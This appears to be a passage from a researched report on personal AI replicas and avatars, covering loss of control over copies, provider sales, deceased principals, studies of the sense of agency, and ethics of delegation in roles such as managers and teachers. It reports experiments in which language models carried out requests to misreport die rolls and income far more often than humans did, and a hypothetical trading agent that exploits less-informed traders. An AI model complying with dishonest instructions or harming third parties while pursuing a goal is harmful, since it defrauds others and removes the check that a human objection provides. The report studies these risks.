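A principal may not control every computer that holds their replica. Danaher and Nyholm compare a digital duplicate of a person with an imagined biological one. The biological duplicate could cause many of the same harms, but it would be in only one place at a time, so people could lock it up or, in the extreme case, kill it. A digital duplicate consists of files, which are easy to copy and hard to destroy. After music became digital, it was virtually impossible to stop people from sharing it, and Danaher and Nyholm expect the same difficulty with duplicates.

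This argument does not require the duplicate to be intelligent at all, because people do the copying, whereas discussions of losing control over AI usually concern systems far more intelligent than people. Danaher and Nyholm set out conditions for the ethical use of duplicates and suspect that reducing such risks will be the hardest one to meet. They leave it to others to judge whether better security or a "kill switch" would be enough.

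CarynAI is a partial example. After Marjorie took her replica to BanterAI, Forever Voices kept maintaining what The Conversation calls a "rogue version". The company already had the files, so nobody had to steal them. Deletion also becomes less certain as more parties hold a copy. If ten companies each have a copy, and each independently has a 95% chance of deleting it when asked, there is about a 40% chance that at least one copy survives.

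A copied song plays on almost any device, but many replicas depend on a provider's model, and their instructions and memories are less useful without it. A replica built on a small model that runs on an ordinary computer has less of this protection. Even if the principal deletes every copy, somebody could build a new replica from public recordings, because cloning a voice takes very little recorded speech.

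A principal can cancel a copy's authority more easily than they can find the copy. A replica needs passwords, payment details or other credentials to act on someone's accounts, and if the principal cancels these, they stop working for every copy at once. A copy could still talk to people in the principal's voice and make promises it had no power to keep. Third parties would need some way to check with the principal before relying on what a copy told them.

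### The company that runs the replica

CarynAI stopped answering on 23 October 2023. Police had arrested the founder of Forever Voices, John Meyer, on suspicion of trying to set fire to his apartment. Marjorie, who told reporters that she had not expected it, ended her relationship with the company, according to 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI*. If Forever Voices later kept a version running, as The Conversation reports, it must have done so without her. She lost the replica when she wanted it to run, and then apparently could not stop the company from running it.

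A provider can also sell what it holds. Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On 2 December it named a new company, Smirks and Pangs, as the buyer of its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, or about $32 million with other considerations, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge must still approve the sale at a hearing that begins on 7 December. The buyer would get the brand, website, mobile apps and AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

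When Character.AI is sold in its bankruptcy auction, users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The company says this lets adults keep their characters and chat histories. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that a group of US states objected in November, arguing that the contract does not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policies or honor users' requests to delete their data. The platform has more than 21 million American accounts, and some users had written about self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

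People invented most of these characters or based them on fiction, rather than making replicas of themselves, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The sale of a company that hosts personal replicas would be more serious, because its files might include years of private messages and a working copy of each customer's voice, and a new owner could change what the replicas say or whom they serve.

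Governments can also force a provider to withdraw agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created agents from their Doubao and Qwen chatbots before Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. A principal who relied on such an agent would have lost it even though neither had done anything wrong.

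Contracts can help if they require a provider to delete a replica on request and bind any buyer to the same terms. Anita Gurumurthy, director of the organisation IT for Change, wants Indian law to require notice before a transfer so that users can delete their data first. A principal can also keep their own copy of the source material so that they can rebuild the replica elsewhere, but they then have to protect that copy too.

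### When the principal can no longer correct it

A replica can outlive its principal. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes several that have appeared in public. The Chinese technology company SenseTime used a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, to deliver a speech months after he died. In 2025, an Arizona court watched a video in which an AI avatar of Chris Pelkey spoke forgiving words to the man who had killed him in a road-rage incident. Pelkey's family had made the video, and the judge praised it, but Pelkey could not confirm that he would have forgiven the man.

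A chatbot that answers new questions poses this problem with every reply, because the dead person never gave that answer and cannot correct it. Earlier consent helps only partly. Jones had reportedly signed over the AI rights to his voice, and his family approved its use in *Fortnite*. This settled who could use the voice, but Jones could not object when the replica swore at players.

After a person dies, relatives can take over supervising the replica, though their interests may differ from the dead person's and from one another's. The parents of the singer Qiao Renliang were outraged when fans made an avatar of him without asking them. In another Chinese case, a family asked the company Super Brain for an avatar of a man who had died in a car accident. His elderly mother spoke to it in a video call and believed it was her son, according to The Straits Times' *China seeks to rein in risks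 from AI ‘digital humans’*. The company's founder called this a "well-intentioned lie" and said Super Brain always gets the family's consent, but the family's consent did not protect the mother from being deceived.

The law gives the dead limited protection. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover their personal data. China's draft rules of April 2026 would require labels on digital humans and forbid using personal information to clone people without their consent. Spitale and Germani want the person to state their wishes before death, the family or estate to look after the replica, and the replica to have as little power to act as possible. One option they discuss is to let it use only words the person recorded. That would prevent invented statements, but the result would be closer to a searchable archive than a replica.

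Loss of capacity may be harder to handle than death because it often has no clear date. A person with dementia might still receive requests for approval and tap "Allow" without understanding them. Danaher and Nyholm warn that such a person may be unable to tell the duplicate from themselves. Both would stop its use in that case. Somebody else would have to recognise when this happens, so the principal needs to choose that person while still well.

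### What a principal can notice and stop

| Cause | Can the principal notice it? | Can the principal stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Yes, with repeated tests | Yes, by updating or withdrawing the replica |
| Pressure from third parties | Yes, by reading conversations | Yes, by ending conversations or withdrawing the replica |
| Hijacking | Only if the effects are visible | Largely, by removing powers a hijacker could use |
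| A model that exceeds its mandate | Yes, from independent records | Usually, by revoking access |
| A provider that closes or is sold | Usually, but perhaps too late | No |
| Secret copying | Only if a copy comes to light | No, but they can cancel its credentials |
| Death or loss of capacity | No, or not reliably | Only through arrangements made beforehand |

These answers depend on the principal having time to check what the replica says. Marjorie found out what CarynAI was saying by reading its logs, but nobody could read 1,300 hours of conversation every two days. She would have had to rely on samples or on software that flagged the worst exchanges.

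An expiry date on the replica's credentials is probably the most useful precaution if someone secretly copies the replica or the principal loses mental capacity, because it works even when nobody has noticed the problem. Renewal should require more than a tap on a screen, or a principal who no longer understands what they are approving could keep the replica running indefinitely.

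## What people feel when their avatar acts without them

CarynAI did things its principal never wanted, but how detached a principal feels does not always match how the avatar behaves. Two feelings are involved, and they usually occur together. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing an action, and *body ownership* is the feeling that a body or body part is one's own.

A person can feel ownership without agency, or agency without ownership, because the two feelings depend on different information. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a fake hand in time with the participant's hidden hand, and people often start to feel that the fake hand is theirs, although they cannot move it. Matching sight and touch are enough for ownership. Agency depends more on whether a movement matches what the person intended, so someone moving a cursor feels agency over it without feeling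 that it is part of their body.

People can even feel agency over movements they did not make. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants kept their arms at their sides under a smock while somebody behind them reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the other person's arms, particularly if they heard an instruction before each movement. An avatar that announces its next action might likewise make the person it represents feel more in control without giving them any way to stop it.

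When an agent sent an email without asking, the students it acted for were surprised. Pochampally and colleagues compare their reaction to "automation surprise", the confusion pilots felt when cockpit systems took correct but unexpected actions.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Researchers distinguish a feeling of agency, which accompanies an action without reflection, from a judgement of agency, which a person makes afterwards. Questionnaires measure the judgement, for example with a question about how much the person caused an event.

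The feeling of agency is harder to measure because asking people about it makes them reflect, so researchers measure how people perceive time instead. When somebody's voluntary act causes a clear effect, the two seem closer together in time than they are, which is called *intentional binding*. If a light comes on 500 milliseconds after people press a key and they estimate the interval at 450, the error of −50 milliseconds suggests they felt agency over the light. When people move involuntarily, the interval tends to seem longer than it was.

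Didion and colleagues used both measures to study what people feel when a computer carries out their instruction. In the more realistic of their two online experiments, with 47 people in the analysis, participants tried to make a game character collect points. In some rounds, they pressed the left or right arrow key, a synthetic voice repeated the direction, and the character moved. In others, they could press only the space bar, and the computer chose a direction at random. Participants estimated the time either from the key press to the voice or from the voice to the movement.

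Participants underestimated the first interval by an average of 42 milliseconds, after an adjustment for its length. Their average error for the second was +31 milliseconds, which did not differ reliably from zero. Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt agency over the computer's immediate response but not over the final outcome, whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when participants judged whether they had caused the movement, they mostly said they had if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not if they had pressed the space bar.

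The experiment is better evidence of weaker binding for the outcome than of no binding at all. The adjustment probably centres all the errors around zero, so a negative average for one interval raises the average for the other. The researchers report similar patterns in the unadjusted errors only for their first, simpler experiment. The second interval also started with the computer's voice rather than the participant's own action. Still, the people who chose a direction fully controlled where the character went, and the measure gave no sign that they felt that control.

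### A double that moves by itself

People lose some of their connection to an avatar when it acts alone, but they might keep part of it if the avatar looks like them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in virtual reality with 24 people in *Out of Control*. They were interested in motor learning, where a patient might watch their own double demonstrate a movement correctly.

Participants saw a room through the eyes of an avatar and could see its reflection in a virtual mirror. In each of four trials, they either controlled the avatar to build a castle from nine blocks or watched it build the castle by itself. The avatar either had the participant's face and a clone of their voice or looked and sounded like a stranger. In every trial it made remarks such as "Halfway there, it's going well!" Participants then rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7.

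| Rating | Person controls the avatar | Avatar moves by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and motor control | 4.40 | 3.34 |
| Feeling that the avatar is oneself | 3.83 | 3.09 |
| Unease | 3.22 | 4.01 |
| Frustration | 2.52 | 3.38 |
| Body ownership | 3.99 | 4.04 |

Autonomy lowered the sense of agency but made no difference to body ownership. This fits the idea that agency and ownership are separate, but the ownership scores should be read with caution. Three of the five statements on that scale describe a lack of ownership, such as feeling that the body was someone else's. The average stayed almost exactly at the midpoint in all four versions, which would also happen if answers to the positive and negative statements had cancelled out.

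The likeness did not reliably increase agency, although earlier work by Jung and colleagues had found that people felt more control over a personalised avatar than a generic one, even when its movements did not match theirs. The likeness did strongly affect whether people felt that the avatar was them. An avatar that looked like the participant but moved by itself scored 3.94 on this, while one that looked like a stranger but was fully under the participant's control scored 3.08. Part of the gap is almost automatic, because one of the four statements used to measure this was that the avatar had similar attributes to the participant. Even so, people seem able to identify with an avatar that they know they are not controlling.

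This identification was not always pleasant. One participant described the double as "a copy or clone of me" and felt they were clashing with it. Participants faced the mirror 63% of the time when the avatar moved by itself and 34% when they controlled it, though they had little else to do while it moved by itself. Watching the avatar might help them learn movements, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone did.

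### Speech that continues in a cloned voice

An avatar that finishes a person's argument might affect them more than one that stacks blocks, since people usually regard their opinions as their own. *Is it Me?* (Zhang, Villa and El Ali, 2026) presents ProxyMe, a virtual-reality system built to study this. The user answers a computer-controlled character's question aloud. Software transcribes the answer, and a language model edits or extends it. The user's avatar then speaks the new text, either in a clone of the user's voice or in a neutral synthetic one, while the user watches from outside the avatar's body.

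ProxyMe is a prototype, and its developers have not yet reported how people react to it. They plan to have people discuss moral dilemmas while the avatar repeats their argument, improves it or argues for the opposite conclusion. Participants would then rate how much they felt like the author of what the avatar said.

The last version is the most revealing, because it would show whether a familiar voice can make people accept an opinion they have just argued against. The developers also worry that people who use such a system for long may lose track of which statements were theirs. This could also distort tests of a replica's fidelity, because people who adopt their replica's opinions will agree with it more often, even if it has become no better at predicting their views.

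The avatar's delay in responding may make users experience its speech as somebody else's turn in the conversation, whatever voice they hear. The avatar starts speaking on average 11.6 seconds after the user stops, and generating the voice takes 7.5 of those seconds. The longest interval in the experiments by Didion and colleagues was 0.7 seconds.

### Which robots people want to control

*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a household study, asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of the same robot. The first was fully autonomous, and the second learned from the user's demonstrations. A professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth. Nobody used a real robot, so the ratings reflect how much agency people expected to have, not what they felt during an action.

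The researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings, which ran from 1 to 5:

**Predicted agency = 3.37 − 0.87A − 2.00T + 0.98AT**

A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if a third party controls or programs the robot. The manufacturer of the fully autonomous robot counts as a third party. The last term applies only when A and T are both 1. The prediction is about 3.4 for the robot that the user operates, 2.5 for the one the user teaches, 1.5 for the fully autonomous robot and 1.4 for the one a professional operates. If the user trusts the professional, the prediction for that last robot rises by 1.25 to about 2.6.

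Involving an outsider thus reduced expected agency much more than autonomy did. This is encouraging for replicas that people train themselves. However, the user could also take over the taught robot with a controller at any time, which may partly explain its higher rating. A replica built on a company's language model falls between the taught robot and the manufacturer's robot, because the principal supplies the examples and the company determines much of the rest.

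Preferences also varied with the task. People preferred the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail. They most often wanted to operate the robot themselves when playing a board game with an ill mother, and one participant asked "which robot best represents me". They overwhelmingly ranked their own control first for fetching medication and preparing a snack for a child with allergies, and ranked the fully autonomous robot last. Yang, Patel and colleagues also found that people wanted to be more involved when a robot helped them than when a person did. All 21 participants were aged 18 to 34, and 18 were women, so other groups may prefer different levels of control, particularly disabled people who would depend on such a robot every day.

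### What the other person notices

Other people cannot feel what the principal feels, so they have to guess who is acting. Researchers call this guess *perceived agency*, which is easy to confuse with the principal's own sense of agency. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to this guess when control passes between a person and software during a conversation.

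Each of 24 participants interviewed four virtual characters, asking all of them the same five questions. A human controlled one character throughout, and software controlled another. After the second answer, control of the third character switched from human to software, and control of the fourth switched from software to human. Before each interview, the researchers told the participant truthfully who was in control at the start, but did not mention that this might change.

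Participants' beliefs about who controlled the characters stayed close to what they had first been told and seen. They rated characters that started under human control as more human than those that started under software control, and the researchers found no evidence that switching control changed this. Participants later learned that control might have switched. They then watched recordings of their interviews and moved a slider to show who they thought was in control, but their ratings still did not shift reliably after a switch in either direction.

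Participants interpreted the same behaviour in opposite ways. Smooth movement could seem human, or "too smooth" and therefore artificial. Thirteen people took an empty pause as a sign of a computer at work, but 19 took visible signs of thinking, such as a shift of gaze, as evidence of a human.

Liking followed the actual controller more closely. Participants liked a character more when a human took over from the software, and less when the software took over from a human, than when the original controller stayed. They apparently responded to the live person without realising that the controller had changed.

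The "software" was a set of recordings of the same experimenter who controlled the characters live, so the difference between the two was unusually small. Participants also could not ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed a recording. A working AI could be easier to spot. But if software imitates its principal well, telling people at the start who is in control will not be enough. Somebody who begins a conversation with the principal may attribute to them everything the avatar says after the principal has left, so the avatar should announce each handover.

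### Cheating through a machine

Detachment can also affect how people behave. Delegation can increase *moral distance*, the separation a person feels from the harm they cause, because somebody or something else carries out the act. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether this makes people more willing to cheat.

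In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. The true total was 35, so reporting a six every time would earn an extra 25 cents. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
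| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, a person had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the roll was a two. With the dial, they could set the program to seek profit without telling it to misreport anything. A second study, of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same rates of cheating among the half who did.

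The figure for the dial somewhat exaggerates the effect. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. But the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, so this way of counting does not explain all of the difference.

The third study tested instructions in ordinary language, which is how most principals now instruct an avatar. About 25% of the instructions that 390 people wrote asked for some dishonesty, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. People did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. A fourth study, which involved declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, did find a small difference. Principals intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%.

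Human and machine agents differed more in how they responded to requests for full cheating. Humans carried out about 25% to 40% of these requests, although they earned more by obeying. Machines carried out about 60% in the tax study and 95% in the die-roll study. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's message, but it is impractical because someone would have to write such a ban for every task.

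A human assistant can object to a dishonest instruction, giving the person who gave it a chance to reconsider, but an avatar that obeys removes that chance. After trying both, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues therefore suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, or even making it the default.

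Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. People who plan their contributions in advance may be less tempted to hold back when others do. The effect probably depends on the task and on whether the instructions let people avoid stating what they want.

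### When an avatar fits too well

The idea of moral distance depends on the principal feeling less like the author of what the avatar does. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous, unpublished theoretical draft with no data of its own, argues that a well-fitted avatar could be dangerous for the opposite reason.

Its main example is an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. The agent's choices look like ones she would have made, and its results stay close to her targets. As competition increases, it starts to exploit less-informed traders in thinly traded securities. She can see the trades but does not stop them, because they look like her own strategy working well.

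The draft builds on research suggesting that the sense of agency depends partly on how easily an intention leads to a choice. If an avatar proposes just what its principal was about to choose, the choice feels like the principal's own even though the avatar made it. The draft calls this state *proxy agency*. It then assumes that people question whether an action is moral when something about it seems wrong or foreign. A familiar action would not prompt that question, so the principal would notice harm later than if a stranger had caused it. Under this account, the principal may still be fully responsible for harm they failed to notice.

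According to the draft, being able to override the agent at any time helps the investor only if she sees a reason to do it. Showing her more information may not help either if she credits the trades to her own skill.

The draft also proposes a test in which people play a game with a shared resource through an avatar. The avatar would be either generic or personalised with the person's past choices, and would be tested at four levels of autonomy. The draft predicts that the sense of agency will fall steadily as a generic avatar gains autonomy, but will stay high with a personalised one, or even peak when the avatar suggests or drafts an action and the person selects or approves it. If the avatar became aggressive, people with a personalised one should be slower to stop it than people with a generic one. The theory would fail if they intervened as soon as the harm began.

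If the prediction is right, people check least carefully at the approval step, where most current agents place human control. Many users do approve almost everything, but boredom could explain this just as easily as a feeling of authorship could.

Existing experiments support only parts of the argument. Participants who watched their double build a castle identified with it to some extent, but the double had only their face and voice and did not replicate their judgement. Köbis and colleagues did not personalise their machines or measure the sense of agency, so their results cannot show which explanation is right. Current replicas predict consequential decisions too poorly to give many principals an avatar that fits them as well as the investor's. That accuracy may not be necessary. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people could not reliably tell which agent matched them better, so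 an avatar might feel like an extension of its principal even if it chose differently.

The two explanations could apply to different kinds of avatar. Someone who gives a generic agent a vague goal may feel that its dishonesty has little to do with them, while someone with a personalised replica may feel so much like the author of its actions that they stop checking them. Increasing people's sense of agency would help in the first case but could make the second worse.

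### Feeling in control and being in control

A feeling of control is weak evidence of control. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. In their own experiment, the people who chose the character's direction were in control but apparently did not feel it. A principal can test whether they control an avatar by trying to stop it or change its course.

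A principal also doesn't need to feel attached to everything an avatar does. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's choices about delegation reflected trust, financial benefit and how much they valued taking part in the activity. Someone who sends an avatar to wait on hold with an insurance company loses nothing they wanted to experience, but sending one to play a board game with their mother may defeat the purpose of playing. Distance can also be valuable. One proposed use of ProxyMe is in therapy, where people might respond more calmly to their own emotional statements if they heard them from an avatar.

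Whether weak attachment to an avatar is harmless depends on who its unpleasant tasks affect. If an avatar answers abusive messages, the distance protects its principal from insults and leaves nobody else worse off, but if it refuses people refunds, the distance spares the principal a discomfort that might have made them reconsider. For tasks like refusing refunds, principals should state exactly what the avatar is to do to the other person, rather than give it a goal such as reducing costs. In the die-roll experiments, people who had to spell out their instructions were honest far more often than those who set a goal.

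## Which high-impact roles an avatar can fill

An avatar that wrongly refuses a refund does limited harm, and the shop can pay the customer the next day. An avatar that dismisses an employee, or advises doctors to stop treating a patient, could do far more damage. Four features make a role high-impact:

- *Severity*: how much harm a mistake could do.
- *Reversibility*: whether anybody can undo the mistake, and how quickly.
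- *Power over others*: whether the avatar decides things that other people have to accept, such as a grade or a dismissal.
- *Presence*: whether the principal's own attention is part of what the other person is supposed to receive.

A role can have one of these features without the others. A bad wedding speech harms nobody, but guests want the best man to give the speech himself. A pension fund manager has great power over savers who may never wish to meet the manager.

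More accurate replicas, tighter limits and approval steps can all reduce the danger from severe mistakes, irreversible acts and misused power, but they can't make up for the principal's absence. Even if a replica said exactly what its principal would have said, the principal would not have been there to listen. These concerns depend more on the task than on the job title, since the same manager may approve a day's leave and dismiss somebody.

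### Five conditions for using a replica

Danaher and Nyholm argue that creating and using a digital duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions. They wanted a general principle that people with very different ethical views could accept.

The person being copied must give informed consent, both because their identity is at stake and because consent protects them against fraud and misrepresentation. They should know who is making the duplicate and why, be able to try it before anyone else does, and be free to withdraw later. A new use requires new consent. Danaher and Nyholm defend requiring consent even for private fun that some people might consider harmless, such as making a copy of one's boss to shout at. They argue that the copy may not stay private, and that building it takes far more personal data than pinning a picture to a dartboard.

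The duplicate must also have some *positive value* that other people could endorse. Amusing its owner is enough, but a fraudster's profit does not count.

*Transparency* means that third parties know they are dealing with a duplicate. When a doctor's copy tells a patient that they have cancer, the patient will probably take the news more seriously if they believe the copy is the doctor. Hiding that it is a copy would exploit the patient's trust in a person. Someone who trusts software more than doctors also needs to know.

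The fourth condition is appropriate *risk mitigation*. Normally, the party with the most control over the duplicate's effects should reduce the risks, but the duty may fall on whoever benefits most, such as an employer that asks its staff to use duplicates. Danaher and Nyholm suspect this is the hardest condition to meet, mainly because digital files are easy to copy.

Finally, there must be no reason to think the situation requires the person's *authentic presence*. Someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse after work could send a duplicate to listen. The spouse would have somebody to talk to, but would miss their partner's attention, which is much of the conversation's value. Danaher and Nyholm accept that customs differ on this. Paying strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral might seem disrespectful in one culture, but it shows respect in modern Taiwan, as it did in ancient Rome.

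Using a duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions, but one that fails a condition may still be permissible for some other reason. For example, researchers might have good grounds to simulate a recently dead politician who never consented. The principle does not cover whether using a permissible duplicate is wise.

The principle leaves the hardest questions about high-impact roles open. It requires "appropriate" mitigation without specifying how much is appropriate for a medical proxy. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which applies the principle to Holocaust testimony, rephrases the last condition as a question, "Is authentic presence required?", that someone has to answer separately for each role. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* treats the five conditions as little more than a baseline checklist.

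The consent condition also protects only the person being copied. If a manager sends a duplicate to a meeting, the employees must know, but their consent is not required. This is a serious gap when the avatar has power over the people it deals with.

### Dennett's case for a ban

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted the law to go much further. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called for a ban on creating or passing along "counterfeit people", meaning any AI that can pass for a human being, whether or not it copies a real one.

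Dennett compared these fakes to counterfeit money, which governments punish because it undermines trust. People tend to assume that anything that talks like a person has beliefs and intentions. If many of the apparent people online are fake, everyone has to keep checking who is real, and eventually they may be unable to tell. The companies and governments that control the fakes could use them to mislead the public, and many people might stop paying attention. Dennett believed this would endanger democracy, which depends on citizens who understand what they are consenting to. He proposed a watermark like the pattern that protects banknotes, with "horrific penalties" for disabling it. He also wanted companies to be liable for any misuse of their products.

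Dennett had consented to the chatbot version of himself. In one test, he and the chatbot answered the same ten philosophical questions. Experts on his work told the answers apart more often than chance, but they sometimes mistook the chatbot's answers for his. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher suggests that this experience may have contributed to Dennett's unease.

Danaher objects that Dennett assumes harmful uses will outweigh helpful ones, such as personal tutoring. He also speculates that Dennett's argument may be motivated by a threat to the advantages of highly educated people like the two of them, since several early studies found that generative AI helped less skilled workers most. Danaher acknowledges that this could not make the dangers less real. His more useful point is that AI can manipulate people without resembling a person, so a ban on counterfeit people would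 miss part of the problem.

The comparison with counterfeit money is much weaker if an avatar is clearly labelled and its principal has consented, because nobody is passing it off as a person. But a label does not prevent manipulation. Employees who know they are talking to their boss's avatar may still feel they have to agree with it.

### Whether replicas make relationships less valuable

*Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), another paper by Danaher and Nyholm, raises the possibility that even an honest and harmless replica might make its principal less valuable to other people. Many ethicists think that a life is valuable partly because it is scarce, and duplicates let people overcome some of that scarcity. A duplicate can serve several purposes at once, which its principal cannot, but there is still only one principal.

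Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, argued that nothing supports the claim that avatars can make people less scarce. Sweeney (2024), in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, agreed that they cannot, but thought that using avatars could still undermine the value of being unique.

The most important question in choosing an avatar's roles concerns relationships. In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) point out that people can maintain only a limited number of relationships and have only so much time and emotional energy to deepen them. They also distinguish two kinds of value. A relationship has instrumental value if it provides practical benefits such as advice, contacts or entertainment, and intrinsic value if the partners experience it together and usually come to share memories of it.

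On this view, a duplicate can provide some of the instrumental value but almost none of the intrinsic value. If someone sends a duplicate to see their friend Eve, the two friends don't spend time together, and the sender may not even know what happened. A duplicate that keeps a lonely grandparent company between video calls could still do some good, particularly if it sends the grandchild a summary of each conversation. Duplicates might also help close relationships by taking over routine contact, leaving their principals more time for the people they value most.

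This argument rests only on the assumption that some relationships are valuable because both people take part. It does not depend on whether people become less valuable as they become less scarce. In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, Nyholm (2024) replied to Voinea and colleagues and to Lundgren, explaining that the original paper was about people's value as unique individuals and as scarce resources. Lange extended the debate to groups, which can also find it hard to maintain their size and cohesion.

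Voinea, Nyholm, Sweeney and Lange later sought common ground with 19 other authors in a paper that came out of a two-day expert meeting in Singapore in September 2025 (preprint titled *Beyond Deepfakes*, 2025). In the published version, Hurshman and colleagues argue that people should treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts rather than as a general-purpose technology. They would judge each use first by harm and proportionality, and then by four values: permission to use someone's information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each value may differ between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This approach suits high-impact roles better than a single checklist, but someone still has to set the weights for each role.

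### Managers

In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 managers and 10 workers to imagine "manager clone agents", replicas trained on a manager's messages and past decisions. In six two-hour workshops, participants first recalled real cases in which a manager's presence or absence mattered. They then imagined a clone in the manager's place and spent 15 minutes writing a story about it, and the other participants responded as characters in the story.

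Participants hoped a clone could stand in for an absent manager, carry information up and down the hierarchy, take over routine work, and give more people access to the manager's guidance. One manager wrote about sending an avatar with her main points to an important meeting that clashed with a family emergency. Participants would happily hand over routine approvals of invoices, expenses and leave. Another manager imagined setting a range of decisions her clone could approve, with anything outside that range coming back to her.

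Both groups feared being blamed for the clone's mistakes. Some managers worried that they would lose their skills, or that their teams would get on better with the clone. Workers worried about losing contact with the manager. One said that weekly updates and casual chats with the boss help people get promoted. Another saw no reason to respect a manager who "can't be bothered to work with me at all".

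The time that a clone saves may not go to the people who lose contact with the manager. Some managers in the study planned to spend it on senior colleagues, market visits or a wider role. This is the benefit that Voinea and colleagues predicted, since the managers could give more time to relationships they valued more, but their own teams would be worse off.

Managers and workers also disagreed about which tasks need a real person. A vice-president thought onboarding sessions for new employees were repetitive and entirely replaceable, but a worker early in her career thought onboarding was when newcomers most needed a human being. An organisation therefore cannot find out whether presence matters by asking only the person who wants to delegate.

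One worker wanted a human to review every decision to hire, fire or promote someone. Participants also proposed a protected right to "human-only" contact, and a way to appeal AI decisions through a third party or a union. But managers and workers expected companies to replace people who refused to deal with a clone. A right that each worker has to claim individually might therefore protect only those who are hard to replace.

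The study is evidence of what people hope for and fear from clones, but not of how clones would behave, because nobody used one. It had only 23 participants, 20 of them aged 32 or younger. Workers may have been more guarded with managers in the room, although the researchers rotated the speaking order.

Executives who already have replicas disagree about how much to trust them. IT Brew's *So you want to make a digital twin of your IT leader* reports that Mark Thomas, president of an IT governance firm, took five weeks to build limits into his. The twin has to pass any decision beyond its authority to a human. Thomas thinks such twins are not yet ready to deal directly with clients and employees, although Allaire's bot already talks to employees. Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, used his twin for part of an earnings call.

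Approving a day's leave is a small decision that a manager can correct. Dismissal has all four features of a high-impact task: it can cost someone their income, it is hard to reverse, it is an exercise of power, and most people would expect a manager to do it in person. Human review would add little if the manager approved whatever the clone recommended, so a manager deciding whether to dismiss someone should reach their own view before seeing the clone's recommendation.

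### Teachers and advisers

Harvard Business School has tried avatars for two teaching tasks in Foundry, an online boot camp it launched in April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Students can add AI versions of professors to a group chat to get advice on their start-up ideas. They can also practise a pitch in front of video avatars that look like the professors and ask follow-up questions. A poor practice session does the student little harm, and they can try again before they meet a real investor.

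Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer at the school, teaches more than 500 students a year and has limited office hours, so he suggested that students talk to his AI double. The Straits Times reports that this went badly because they wanted to see him in person. The double probably posed no more risk in office hours than in a practice pitch. But Shipley is a former technology chief executive, and students may have hoped for a useful contact or for encouragement from someone whose opinion matters.

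A double is easier to justify for people who would not have met the adviser anyway. Alisa Cohn, an executive coach, used to refer people who could not afford her fee to her podcast and book, and now also refers them to her double. The double doesn't replace time they would have had with her, though they could still lose money by following bad advice.

An adviser may have little idea what their double is telling people. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky's double has about 100 conversations a day, probably too many for him to read. Advisers can at least keep their doubles away from subjects where a mistake would have serious consequences.

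An avatar could draft comments on a student's work and suggest a mark, but a teacher should check both before they count, because a mark can affect the student's future and the student has to accept it. Many students would also want a teacher to tell them in person that they were failing.

### Job candidates

Managers and teachers have power over the people who meet their avatars, but job candidates have less power than the recruiters who meet theirs. *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (Stoller, 2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform launched by Ashutosh Garg, chief executive of the recruitment software company Eightfold AI. Job seekers upload their résumé, LinkedIn profile and work samples, and the platform creates a twin that recruiters can question through a link.

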